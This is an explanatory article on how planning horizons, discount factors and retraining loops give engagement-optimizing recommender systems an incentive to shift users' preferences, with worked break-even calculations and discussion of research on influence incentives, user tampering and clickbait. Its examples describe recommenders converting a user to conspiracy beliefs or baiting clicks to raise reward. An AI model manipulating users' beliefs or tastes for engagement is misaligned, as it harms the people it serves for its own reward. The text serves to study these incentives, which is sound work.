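# How discount factors and retraining schedules shape a recommender's incentive to manipulate its users

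## Background: recommenders, preferences and planning horizons

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, articles or products, to show each user of a service. Operators usually score it by engagement, meaning clicks, watch time or other measured responses to its choices. Suppose a video feed shows one user ten videos a day. She clicks on six in ten cooking videos and three in ten videos of political commentary, so a feed of only cooking earns six clicks a day. Suppose also that a week of only political commentary would give her a taste for it, and that she would then click on eight in ten of those videos. Compared with showing only cooking, the feed would lose 21 clicks during that week and gain two clicks a day afterwards.

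A feed that maximizes only today's clicks keeps showing her cooking indefinitely, while one that maximizes clicks over the coming year does better by first turning her into a follower of politics. The numbers are invented, but the structure is general. The two feeds differ only in how far ahead they count clicks. Both are rewarded for clicks, and neither is instructed to change her tastes.

### The recommender as a decision process

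Researchers often model this problem as a Markov decision process, the standard description of choosing step by step when each choice affects what comes next. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a version for media feeds with five parts:

- The **state** is what the recommender has on record about the user. It might hold her clicks in each content category over the last hour, the last six hours and the last day.
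- An **action** is the recommendation of one item or of a bundle of items.
- The **transition function** gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The **reward** is a number computed from engagement, such as a click or a like.
- The **discount factor**, γ, sets how much future rewards count against immediate ones.

A policy is the rule the recommender uses to pick an item based on the state. Reinforcement learning methods search for a policy with a high total reward by trying actions and learning from the results.

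Two users with the same recorded state can respond differently to the same item. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on a fourth article, about federal politics. The model therefore needs a variable outside the record for the user's preference state, meaning whatever in the user determines how she responds to items. This state affects her next response, and what the recommender shows her affects her next preference state. Without that second effect, the recommender would lose by showing the week of political commentary and gain nothing later.

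In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the user's condition as θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They let θ determine the reward itself, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans let it act on the transitions. This makes little difference for a recommender rewarded for clicks, because in both models the user scores each recommendation according to her condition at that moment, even if earlier recommendations shaped it.

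A recommender can also get more clicks by changing users' preferences, even if it has no explicit model of them. If users who saw a lot of political commentary in March click more in April, that pattern is in the data, and a method that maximizes long-run clicks can learn it.

### Discounting, effective horizon and myopia

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual quantity to maximize, the return, as a weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

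G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ, so the current reward counts in full and the next is multiplied by γ. If every step yielded one click, the discounted sum would be 1/(1−γ) clicks. This number is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead consequences still matter.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a click 7 steps ahead | Weight of a click 30 steps ahead |
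|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.008 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The top row describes a myopic recommender, which picks each item only for its immediate reward. If one step is one day, the first extra click from the week of politics arrives seven steps ahead. At γ = 0.5, that click is worth less than a hundredth of a click today, and the recommender keeps showing cooking. At γ = 0.99, it keeps almost its full value. Whether the recommender switches to politics depends on the sizes of the loss and the gain as well as on γ.

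Discounting can also be read as a fixed chance, 1−γ, that the process ends at each step, as in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016). A γ of 0.99 then amounts to assuming that the user has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving for good after every step, and so stays for 100 steps on average. Some users stay much longer, so the effective horizon is not a cut-off. Rewards more than 100 steps away still carry about 37% of the total weight, and a large enough gain beyond the horizon can determine what the recommender chooses.

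Small changes in γ can also reverse the best action. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with toy problems in which an agent picks a branch at a fork. In one, the better branch switches when γ passes 0.5. In another it switches twice, so very short-sighted and very far-sighted agents go left while those in between go right. Lengthening an agent's horizon therefore does not always shift its behaviour in the same direction.

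Engineers often pick γ for reasons unrelated to influence on users. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* notes that 0.99 is the most common value in a popular set of simulated robot-control tasks, although researchers judge performance on those tasks over 1,000 steps, ten times the effective horizon. Lefebvre and Durand, in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find evidence that a shorter planning horizon can help when the agent sees only part of the state. A recommender sees only part of its users' preferences, so an operator might choose a short horizon simply because it performs better.

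Some analyses drop γ and add up unweighted rewards over a fixed number of steps, H. Carroll and colleagues do this, and in their notation a myopic system has H = 1. Both γ and H depend on what counts as a step, which can be one video, one session or one day, so they are hard to interpret unless the length of a step is specified.

### Deploying, logging, retraining

Commercial recommenders mostly learn in rounds, although the decision process above suggests a single learner in continuous contact with a user. Operators train a model on past data, deploy it, log how users respond, retrain on the log and deploy the result. *IntHQ* (2026) describes this loop at the mapping service Amap. The serving system logs its responses and the users' feedback, engineers' pipelines assemble the next training round from those logs, and the updated model is deployed to the serving machines.

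The retraining interval, the time between two refits of the model, can differ between systems by a factor of about a thousand. *TGR* (2026) gives weekly retraining as an example of its schedule, with a separate daily job that refreshes outdated records about users. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes updating the model daily on that day's interactions, partly to make it more sensitive to shifts in preference. The system in *Sona Technical Report* (2026) sends an updated model to its servers every ten minutes, and half of all user events affect the live model within 45 minutes. The Sona pipeline also feeds the same events to candidate models, so its operators can compare several versions as they learn.

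*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reduces the cycle to a short algorithm with an explicit retraining interval, Δ. Simulated users take the recommender's suggestion with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves. The algorithm adds every choice to the dataset, and after more than Δ epochs have passed, the recommender retrains on all the data collected so far.

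The recommender therefore helps produce its own training data. If last month's model showed a lot of political commentary and some users came to like it, this month's model trains on data from users who now like it. The new model will recommend more political commentary even if it optimizes only for the next click.

### Influence incentives and the baseline problem

Showing people things changes them, at least a little, so a claim that a recommender influences its users needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which always takes a designated "do nothing" action. They call the way a user's θ would evolve under this policy its natural evolution. Because chance may affect how θ evolves, natural evolution is a probability distribution over sequences of θ. A policy influences the user if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if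 every policy that maximizes it influences the user, so there is no such incentive if even one of the best policies leaves the user's natural evolution unchanged.

In their main example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Before he is converted, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and the content at −100. Afterwards, he rates the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. An objective that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step therefore creates an influence incentive over three steps but not over two.

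Most people would object to what happens to Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give a second, mathematically identical example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, exercises, and then wants to be nudged in future. Many people would call this help, though some would call it paternalism. A definition of manipulation based only on the mathematics must apply to both cases or to neither.

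Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because it is unclear what a feed would show if the recommender did nothing. Researchers have compared recommenders with reverse-chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and having no platform at all. These baselines can lead to different conclusions. A chronological feed in an election month would show our cooking enthusiast plenty of politics, so a policy that gives her a taste for it might count as influence against one baseline and not against another. Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice and defend it as a tool for theory. It works for that purpose as long as researchers always state the baseline.

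Their definition is deliberately broad enough to cover side effects. They imagine an objective that rewards a policy only for being random. The best policy then shows random items, and if those items happen to change users, the objective has an influence incentive even though no reward depends on the change. Manipulation, in the sense that matters for planning horizons, is the narrower case of influence pursued because it raises later engagement. The term covers the trainer as well as the conspiracy feed if the trainer is after later engagement, whether or not the user is worse off.

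### From an available gain to learned behaviour

Kasirzadeh and Evans get closer to this narrower sense with their concept of user tampering. They draw the decision process as a causal diagram and look for paths that run from a recommendation, through the user's preference state, to a later reward. Such a path shows that the recommender could affect its reward through the user's preferences. If some change in those preferences would also raise the expected reward, they say the system has an instrumental goal to cause that change, and they call user tampering "learnable". A myopic objective gives no weight to an action's effect along this path, because the effect arrives at least one step late.

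Learnable does not mean learned. For that they add a counterfactual test. Take the policy that training actually produced, and compare it with the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two ever choose differently in the same state, the system exploits user tampering. By this test the random policy is innocent, since it would be the same in both worlds. (They also ran a simulation, in which a learning agent did come to exploit its simulated users.)

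The test can still give a false positive for planning. For example, a myopic recommender might be trained on users whose taste for politics grew because they kept seeing it. Heavy past exposure to politics then predicts more clicks on politics in the real world but not in the counterfactual one. The policies trained in the two worlds can therefore recommend different things to a user with that exposure, although both optimize only for the next click.

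*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Their example is a recommender that could raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict. This incentive is present whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm can hide it, but an outer process that compares whole models by their results may reveal it again, as the paper's experiments show. Even then the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which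 recommendations drive people away, or because improving the predictions works better.

This usage differs from Carroll and colleagues', which can cause confusion. For them, shortening the horizon changes the objective and so removes the influence incentive in Bob's case. For Krueger and colleagues, the long-run gain remains in the environment, and myopia only keeps the learner from finding it. Krueger and colleagues' usage is more useful when someone may later change the training procedure. It also gives a reason for caution about test results, since a recommender that leaves preferences alone in a test may have no revealed incentive to change them, or may just be too weak or too briefly trained to act on one.

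Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can cause this shift by changing the mix of users, as when people who dislike the feed leave, or by changing what the same users like. Only the second is preference drift, though either can raise average engagement. Drift can occur even when the recommender has no incentive to cause it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. A fully myopic recommender can therefore change its users' preferences a lot, even though no gain from that change affects what it recommends.

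## When shifting a user's preferences repays its cost

Compared with a cooking-only feed, a feed that shifts the cooking enthusiast towards politics loses 21 clicks in the first week and gains two a day afterwards. It is one click behind after 17 days and one click ahead after 18. A recommender that maximizes total clicks will therefore change her tastes if it counts clicks over 18 days, but not if it counts them over 17.

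The same calculation applies wherever a recommender loses engagement first and gains it later. The general version below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose that shifting a preference takes k steps and, for now, that the shift is permanent. The influence cost, c, is the engagement the recommender loses in each of those steps, and the influence gain, g, is the extra engagement it gets in every later step. Both are relative to the best policy that leaves the preference alone.

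Over H steps the recommender loses c in each of k steps and gains g in each of the remaining H − k. Influence pays when

(H − k)g > kc, which rearranges to H > k(1 + c/g).

The right-hand side is the break-even horizon. It is the sum of k, the time before any gain arrives, and kc/g, the time needed to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues describe both delays in words. An agent cannot carry out a plan longer than its horizon, and even a feasible plan gives up some reward that later rewards must outweigh. When the horizon is between k and k(1 + c/g), the recommender can shift the user's preferences but gets more reward by not doing so.

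If c = 0.2 clicks per step, g = 0.05 and k = 5, the recommender gives up one click in total and needs 20 further steps to recover it. Influence therefore breaks even at H = 25 steps and yields a net gain in clicks when H is larger.

The speed of the shift matters as well as the total number of clicks lost. Suppose a more gradual shift also loses one click in total, but spreads the loss over 20 steps at 0.05 clicks per step. The break-even horizon rises to 40 steps because the gain starts later. A recommender that plans 30 steps ahead would make the abrupt shift if it were available, but not the gradual one.

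### Break-even with discounting

With a discount factor, the losses run from step 0 to step k − 1 and add up to c(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), or c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The gains start at step k and continue indefinitely, which makes them worth gγᵏ/(1 − γ). Influence pays when the gains are larger:

gγᵏ > c(1 − γᵏ), which rearranges to γᵏ > c/(c + g).

In the worked example, c/(c + g) is 0.8, so shifting the user's preferences increases total discounted clicks only if γ exceeds the fifth root of 0.8, about 0.956. That corresponds to an effective horizon of about 23 steps. At γ = 0.95, the discounted loss is 0.90 clicks and the discounted gain is 0.77, so the recommender does not shift the user's preferences. At γ = 0.96, the loss is 0.92 and the gain is 1.02, so it does.

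| Case | c | g | k | Break-even H | Break-even γ | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 25 | 0.956 | 23 |
| Gain halved | 0.2 | 0.025 | 5 | 45 | 0.977 | 43 |
| Shift takes one step | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Gentle route | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 40 | 0.966 | 29 |
| Cooking to politics | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17.5 | 0.930 | 14 |

When the shift takes a single step, the two kinds of horizon are exactly equal at break-even. When it takes longer, the effective horizon at break-even is always the shorter of the two, because a discounted sum still gives some weight to gains far beyond 1/(1−γ). An engineer who computed a break-even horizon of 25 might choose γ = 0.957, with an effective horizon of about 23, to stay below it, but the recommender would still gain from influencing users. For the gentle route, the two break-even horizons differ by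 about 11 steps.

The common setting of γ = 0.99 is far above the threshold in every row. At that setting, with k = 5, influence is worthwhile if g is more than about 5% of c. A recommender would then give up 0.2 clicks per step for five steps to gain little more than 0.01 clicks per step permanently.

### Preferences that fade

Few tastes last for ever without reinforcement. Let the user keep a fraction ρ of the shift from one step to the next, and let influence take one step. The recommender loses c now, gains g at the next step, then gρ, then gρ², and so on. The discounted gain is gγ/(1 − ργ). Setting this against c gives the condition

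γ > c/(g + cρ).

Fading acts like a second discount factor that applies only to the gain. It limits the total gain from influence to g/(1 − ρ), even if the recommender does not discount the future (γ = 1). If this limit is no larger than c, or equivalently if c(1 − ρ) ≥ g, influence yields no net gain at any discount factor.

With c = 0.2 and g = 0.05 as before:

| ρ | Total gain without discounting | Break-even γ | Effective horizon at that γ |
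|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | none | none |

As ρ falls, the threshold rises slowly at first and then very fast. At ρ = 0.8 the recommender needs an effective horizon of 21 steps, at 0.76 it needs about 100, and at 0.75 no horizon is long enough. If the estimate of ρ is off by a modest amount, a feed that looks safe at every horizon could therefore have an influence incentive at γ = 0.99.

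*Digital Addiction*, a working paper that fits an economic model to a randomized experiment, found that temporary incentives to cut social media use had persistent effects. This suggests that habits on these platforms do not vanish at once, and that ρ is above 0 for time spent. A taste for a particular kind of content may fade faster or more slowly.

### Repetition, uncertainty and users who differ

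The formulas assume that the recommender gives up some reward once to influence a typical user, and that the later gain is known. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change the threshold substantially.

A recommender can reinforce a preference as it fades. This probably costs less than the original push, because a user who already half likes politics probably objects less to the next political video. If each reinforcement had the same cost and gain as the original push, repeating a push that produced a net loss would only add to the loss. At ρ = 0.7, a single push never recovers its cost. But if an upkeep cost of 0.01 per step is enough to hold the preference in place, the recommender nets 0.04 per step and recovers its initial cost of 0.2 in five steps, so influence produces a net gain at any horizon above six.

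Influence can also fail. If it works with probability p, and the recommender cannot detect whether it is working until the k steps are over, the expected gain is pg. At p = 0.5, the worked example matches the "gain halved" row of the earlier table, with a break-even horizon of 45. Users who leave the service also lower the expected gain. A recommender that detects early signs of failure can stop and avoid part of the loss, which lowers the threshold.

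Differences between users have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all users would yield g = 0.1 after the shift and the other half would yield nothing. The average is 0.05, so a recommender that must treat everyone alike has a break-even horizon of 25 steps. A recommender that can tell the groups apart has a break-even horizon of 15 steps for the responsive group. With a horizon of 20, the uniform recommender influences nobody, while the personalized one influences half its users. Because recommenders are built to tell users apart, average values of c and g can hide an incentive to influence some of them.

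### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy theorist, Bob, fits the formula with k = 1, because one showing converts him. The first showing earns −100 instead of the 10 for leaving him alone, a loss of 110, and each later one earns 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90. The break-even horizon is 1 + 110/90, or about 2.2 steps, so conversion yields a net gain over three steps but not over two. With discounting, it yields a net gain when γ exceeds 110/200, or 0.55.

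The reward of 10 for leaving Bob alone has little effect on how many steps it takes for conversion to earn more than inaction. If inaction earned r per step, conversion would first earn more at three steps for any r from 0 up to 33. The discount threshold is more sensitive to r. It equals (100 + r)/200, so it would be 0.5 if inaction earned nothing.

Carroll and colleagues give inconsistent thresholds for Bob's case. In their main text, conversion is optimal at any horizon above two, which matches the calculation. But one appendix table lists influence as optimal at every horizon, and another, for systems that replan at each step, lists conversion as optimal at any horizon above one. The replanning table also gives "above two" for Diana and her personal trainer, whose numbers are the same as Bob's. With the ratings as given, conversion earns less than inaction over one or two steps, with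 or without replanning, so it first becomes optimal at three. "Above one" would make sense if inaction earned 0, since the two options would then tie at two steps and the table shows the least desirable of any tied policies.

A recommender doesn't need to plan ahead to keep Bob converted. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100, so even a myopic recommender continues. If it stopped, Bob would return to his natural state. Showing him the content once and then doing nothing loses 110 in each of the first two steps compared with never starting, and nothing later makes up for it. Bob is an extreme case of repeated influence because the actions that keep him converted also produce the reward.

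Slower conversion lengthens the break-even horizon, as the formula predicts. Carroll and colleagues include a variant with Bob's numbers divided by ten, in which the system earns −10 on each of the first two steps and 10 on each step after that, while leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Doubling k doubles the break-even horizon to 4.4. Over four steps, influence earns a total of 0, compared with 4 for leaving the person alone. Over five steps, the totals are 10 and 5.

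Hating the content more would give Bob only limited protection. If he rated it at −1,000 before conversion, the break-even horizon would rise only to about 12.2, and a system with a horizon of 13 would still convert him. To remove the incentive altogether, his dislike would have to grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues discuss this as a form of strategic voting between a person's successive selves. They point out that the converted Bob could respond by inflating his own ratings, and then neither self would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

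Users can protest even less through clicks, because someone who detests political commentary can do no more than ignore it, which leaves the count at zero. For the cooking enthusiast, that caps c at six clicks a day. If a week of videos she refused to open still changed her tastes, the feed would break even after 28 days instead of 17.5.

### Why a long enough horizon always favours a lasting gain

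Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, Theorem 1, for what they call 2-reward processes. In these, the user's θ has two possible values, unshifted and shifted, and starts unshifted. The system can cause the shift by taking one particular action in a state it can reach. The shift is permanent, and every action has a single certain outcome.

The theorem compares long-run averages, meaning the total reward over h steps divided by h as h grows without limit. Suppose some policy, starting just after the shift, has a long-run average that beats the best average of any policy that never causes the shift, by more than a positive margin ε. Then the sum of the user's ratings, each given at the time, creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. The proof has four steps:

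1. Build a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action, performs it, and from then on copies the policy with the high average.
2. Show that the price of getting there does not matter to the average. The opening steps contribute a fixed amount, and a fixed amount divided by h shrinks to nothing. As Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, put it, the average return "ignores any return gathered in finite time".
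3. Conclude that, against any given policy that never influences, the new policy is ahead by more than εh in total once h is large enough.
4. Take the longest of the horizons that the different rivals require. Beyond it none of them can be optimal, so every optimal policy influences the user.

In the model with c, g and k, the two averages differ by g, so the theorem's condition reduces to g > 0. The influence cost and the number of steps drop out because they don't affect the averages. Permanent gains of 0.05 and 0.001 clicks per step both satisfy the condition, but the smaller gain raises the break-even horizon in the worked example from 25 to 1,005. The theorem guarantees that both thresholds exist but doesn't determine their size.

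The margin ε is essential. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence yields a reward of 1 at every step, while the alternative yields a small reward at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence wins at odd horizons and loses at even ones, however long the horizon, because both long-run averages equal 1 and neither builds up a lead.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

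**Irreversibility.** The paper's leading example is not a 2-reward process, because Bob reverts when the system does nothing. The conclusion still holds for him because the system can keep him converted by continuing to show him the content, which gives an average reward of 100, compared with 10 otherwise. The argument needs some policy that can keep the user in the shifted state with a higher average reward than the alternative.

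If a shifted preference fades and the recommender does not top it up, the long-run average returns to its starting value and the theorem does not apply. Influence can still be worthwhile. In the worked example at ρ = 0.9, the recommender gives up 0.2 clicks to shift the preference and gets back 0.5 in total. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for an influence incentive, but not necessary.

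The theorem assumes that the outcome of trying to shift a user is certain. If it is uncertain, the comparison has to start before the attempt and count the failures. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in ten and raises reward by 0.05 per step from then on. The other nine times, it permanently annoys the user and lowers reward by 0.05 per step. The average reward after a successful shift is higher than without influence, as the theorem requires. But the average across successes and failures is 0.04 per step lower than without influence, so no horizon makes the attempt worthwhile.

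Step 4 takes a maximum over rival policies, which Carroll and colleagues justify by saying that a finite process has finitely many policies. This is true if each policy is a fixed rule that maps each state to one action. But elsewhere they let optimal policies depend on the time remaining, and there are infinitely many such policies when the horizon has no limit.

The gap can be repaired. In a finite deterministic process, any long path consists of loops plus a short remainder. The total reward of a policy without influence over h steps can therefore exceed h times the average of the best loop without influence by at most a fixed constant, even if the policy's actions depend on the time step. A lead that grows like εh eventually exceeds any constant.

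The repair fails in an infinite process, and the theorem can fail too. For example, influence might earn 1 per step forever, for a long-run average of 1. Without influence, the system might pick any whole number m at the start, earn 2 per step for m steps, and earn nothing afterwards. Every such choice has a long-run average of 0. But at any horizon H, picking m = H earns 2H, which is more than the H earned through influence.

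### Where the threshold lies

A similar existence result holds for discounting, even when outcomes are uncertain. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that every finite decision process has a threshold below 1, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. At any discount factor γ between this threshold and 1, every optimal policy also has the highest long-run average reward. If only policies that influence the user achieve that average, then every optimal policy at such a γ influences her.

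For a fixed policy, the discounted total is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The totals of two policies can therefore cross only finitely many times between 0 and 1, unless they are equal throughout. A finite process has finitely many fixed policies to compare, so their ranking stops changing once γ is past the last crossing. In the model with c, g and k, the totals with and without influence cross once, where γ^k = c/(c + g). In richer models they can cross several times, and influence may then give the higher total only at short or middle horizons.

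We can know that a last crossing exists without knowing roughly where it is. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites an older bound for deterministic decision processes. If the effective horizon is longer than 8Wn³ steps, any policy that is optimal under discounting also maximizes the long-run average reward. Here n is the number of states and W is the largest absolute reward, with all rewards scaled to whole numbers. Bob has two states, and dividing his ratings by ten makes W equal to 10, so the bound is 640 steps (γ of about 0.998). His true threshold is 2.2 steps (γ of 0.55).

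The bound is loose for Bob because it has to cover every process of that size. Some processes with random transitions do have thresholds at extremely long effective horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues build one that resembles an attempt at influence that is unlikely to succeed. An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or accept a loss to try to reach a state that earns 1 per step forever. The attempt needs several lucky moves in a row, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If each attempt reduces its total reward by 1 and requires three moves, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, trying is worthwhile only at an effective horizon above about 1,000 steps. If it requires nine such moves, the threshold is about a billion steps.

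Bob's case and the long shot both satisfy the existence result. To determine which side of the threshold a feed with γ = 0.99 falls on, an operator needs estimates of c, g, k and ρ for its own users.

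## Why a longer horizon can also remove manipulation

A longer horizon can remove the incentive to manipulate when manipulation raises engagement now but lowers it later, so a short horizon is not always safer. For example, a misleading headline earns a click today and loses some of the reader's trust. A recommender that counts only today's clicks will show it, while one that counts the next month's clicks may not. A longer horizon has the opposite effect when influence lowers engagement at first and raises it later, as shifting a user's taste can if the new taste lasts.

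### The disagreement over myopia

Krueger and colleagues favour myopic learners. They argue that changing the users can only improve future performance, so a learner that counts only the present reward has no incentive to do it. But Minmin Chen, a Google researcher who worked on YouTube's recommender, argued in a 2019 talk that lengthening the horizon can remove some kinds of influence. Two papers on causal diagrams also find an incentive to influence users even at a horizon of one step.

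In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of causal diagram as Kasirzadeh and Evans, but with a single decision about which posts to show. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. They test for an "instrumental control incentive" over the opinions by supposing that the opinions took the value some other choice of posts would have produced, while the posts stayed the same. The incentive exists if this would change the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. In their example, posts that stir strong emotions might make a user's clicks easier to predict, and so raise the click rate.

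*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) finds the same incentive in its own one-decision diagram and proposes removing it by changing the objective instead of the horizon.

These results are compatible with Krueger and colleagues' argument because the two groups model a step differently. Everitt and colleagues' recommender chooses a whole series of posts in one step. The early posts can change the user's opinions before the user reads the later ones, so the recommender can be rewarded for that change within the same step. Krueger and colleagues assume that the change comes after the step's reward has been counted. Their argument probably holds if a step is one video, but if a step is an hour of feed, a recommender with γ = 0 can still gain by changing the user in the first ten minutes.

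The diagrams show where an incentive is possible, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives. They therefore cannot show whether a recommender gains more from influencing users than it loses. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a recommender example to question the method. It concludes that the diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing everything except the decision do not respond to other parts of the system. A user who grows wary after noticing how the feed treats her would break that condition.

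### Three effects of horizon

Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three things that a longer horizon does.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence feasible. If teaching someone to enjoy a difficult subject takes 20 steps, a system trained over 10 steps cannot finish. Influence that was feasible at a short horizon stays feasible at a longer one, so the set of options can only grow.

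A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for the reward it sacrifices. This effect explains the break-even horizon and the theorem that influence which produces a lasting gain in average reward becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

Finally, a longer horizon counts long-term costs. If influencing users raises engagement now and lowers it later, a short horizon includes the rise but leaves out the fall. Of the three effects, only this one can remove an incentive to manipulate, and only when the harm eventually reduces the reward. If a user comes to regret her new tastes but clicks as often as before, her regret does not weaken the recommender's incentive.

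### Clickbait

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the third effect with a user who either trusts the feed or is disillusioned with it. At each step the recommender shows news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more from a trusting user but leaves her disillusioned.

Suppose a trusting user averages 0.5 clicks on a news item and 0.8 on clickbait, but clickbait disillusions her. She then averages 0.1 clicks on news and none on clickbait, until one news item restores her trust. A myopic recommender alternates between clickbait and news, which averages 0.45 clicks per step. Showing only news would average 0.5.

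Over two steps, the totals are:

| First item | Second item | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | Clickbait | 0.8 |
| Clickbait | News | 0.9 |
| News | News | 1.0 |
| News | Clickbait | 1.3 |

The longer horizon removes clickbait from the first step but not the last, because rewards after the last step don't count. In Carroll and colleagues' own solution, the best policy over a fixed episode likewise shows news until the final step and then shows clickbait. A system that replans at every step, always over the next H steps, never reaches a final step, so it shows clickbait at H = 1 and only news at any larger H. With discounting and the numbers above, clickbait stops being worthwhile once γ exceeds 0.75, an effective horizon of four steps.

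Carroll and colleagues' formal definition of influence also treats the last step differently from their examples. In the definition, they compare the user's θ only up to the start of the final step, so taken literally, no policy with a horizon of one can influence anyone. Their examples include the θ that results from the last action, and the clickbait case makes sense only if that θ is included.

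At a horizon of one, the user's disillusionment is a side effect that does not help produce the click. Everitt and colleagues' test therefore finds no control incentive over her trust, although Carroll and colleagues' broader definition counts the change as influence. At longer horizons, her trust affects later clicks, so the recommender does have a control incentive over it, in this case to keep it. The longer horizon helps preserve her trust by making the reward depend on her later state of mind, but that dependence also makes it worthwhile to turn a cooking enthusiast towards politics.

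The same pattern can occur without deception. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and an AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A myopic assistant encourages him because he rates the encouragement highly at the time. An assistant that adds up his ratings over a longer period leaves him alone, because his later unhappiness would lower the total.

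YouTube's own account of its recommender offers some evidence that short-term measures mislead. The company says it learned in 2011 that people were clicking on videos they didn't want. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click through several videos of fans talking about the match before finding any tennis. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time measures something that happens after the click, although it is not a planning horizon. YouTube also found that demoting salacious or tabloid-type content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. This fits the clickbait model, although the company gives no figures for the first few days, when the model predicts a loss.

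*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* describes a podcast recommender designed around outcomes that take weeks or months to appear, and finds that optimizing for them directly substantially improves performance. Serving users better could produce these gains, but so could successfully influencing them, so the result supports the commercial case for long horizons more than the ethical one.

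### Novelty that wears off

Short horizons can also mislead when the user's underlying tastes never change. Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, simulate a user whose engagement with an item depends on how much she inherently likes it and on how new it feels. After the recommender has shown the item m times, engagement is

f(m) = f(m−1) + n·dᵐ − b·(f(m) − v), with f(0) = 0.

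Here v is the item's inherent value to the user, n is the strength of its novelty, and d is the fraction of novelty that survives each showing. The last term pulls engagement towards v at a speed set by b. (The paper writes γ for d, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

An invented example with b = 0.25 and two items shows the effect. The flashy item has v = 0.2, n = 0.5 and d = 0.5, and the plain item has v = 0.5 and no novelty. Engagement with the flashy item peaks at 0.36 on the third showing, then falls towards 0.2, while engagement with the plain item rises slowly towards 0.5. Showing only the flashy item produces more total engagement over runs of up to eight steps, but showing only the plain item produces more over longer runs.

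Lindner and colleagues measure performance by policy regret, the gap between an algorithm's total reward and the total from the best possible sequence of choices, accounting for how different choices would have changed later rewards. The more common measure, external regret, compares the algorithm with the best single option on the rewards that its own run produced, so it ignores how showing an item repeatedly lowers its reward.

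Their algorithm, Single-Peaked Optimism, tries every item a few times and then keeps choosing whichever item has the highest optimistic forecast for the rest of the run. The forecast extends a rising reward in a straight line, up to a maximum, and holds a falling reward at its present level. The researchers prove that without noise the average regret per step shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, provided each item's reward first rises at a slowing rate and then falls, or does only one of the two.

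In the recommender simulation, which adds noise, the algorithm clearly beat six alternatives over long runs, including a greedy rule that repeats whichever item earned most when last shown. It did worse over short runs, as expected, because testing an item that starts slowly helps only if enough steps remain. The user's inherent tastes are fixed, so the long-run gain comes from finding what she already likes. Higher long-run engagement therefore does not by itself show that a recommender has changed anyone's tastes.

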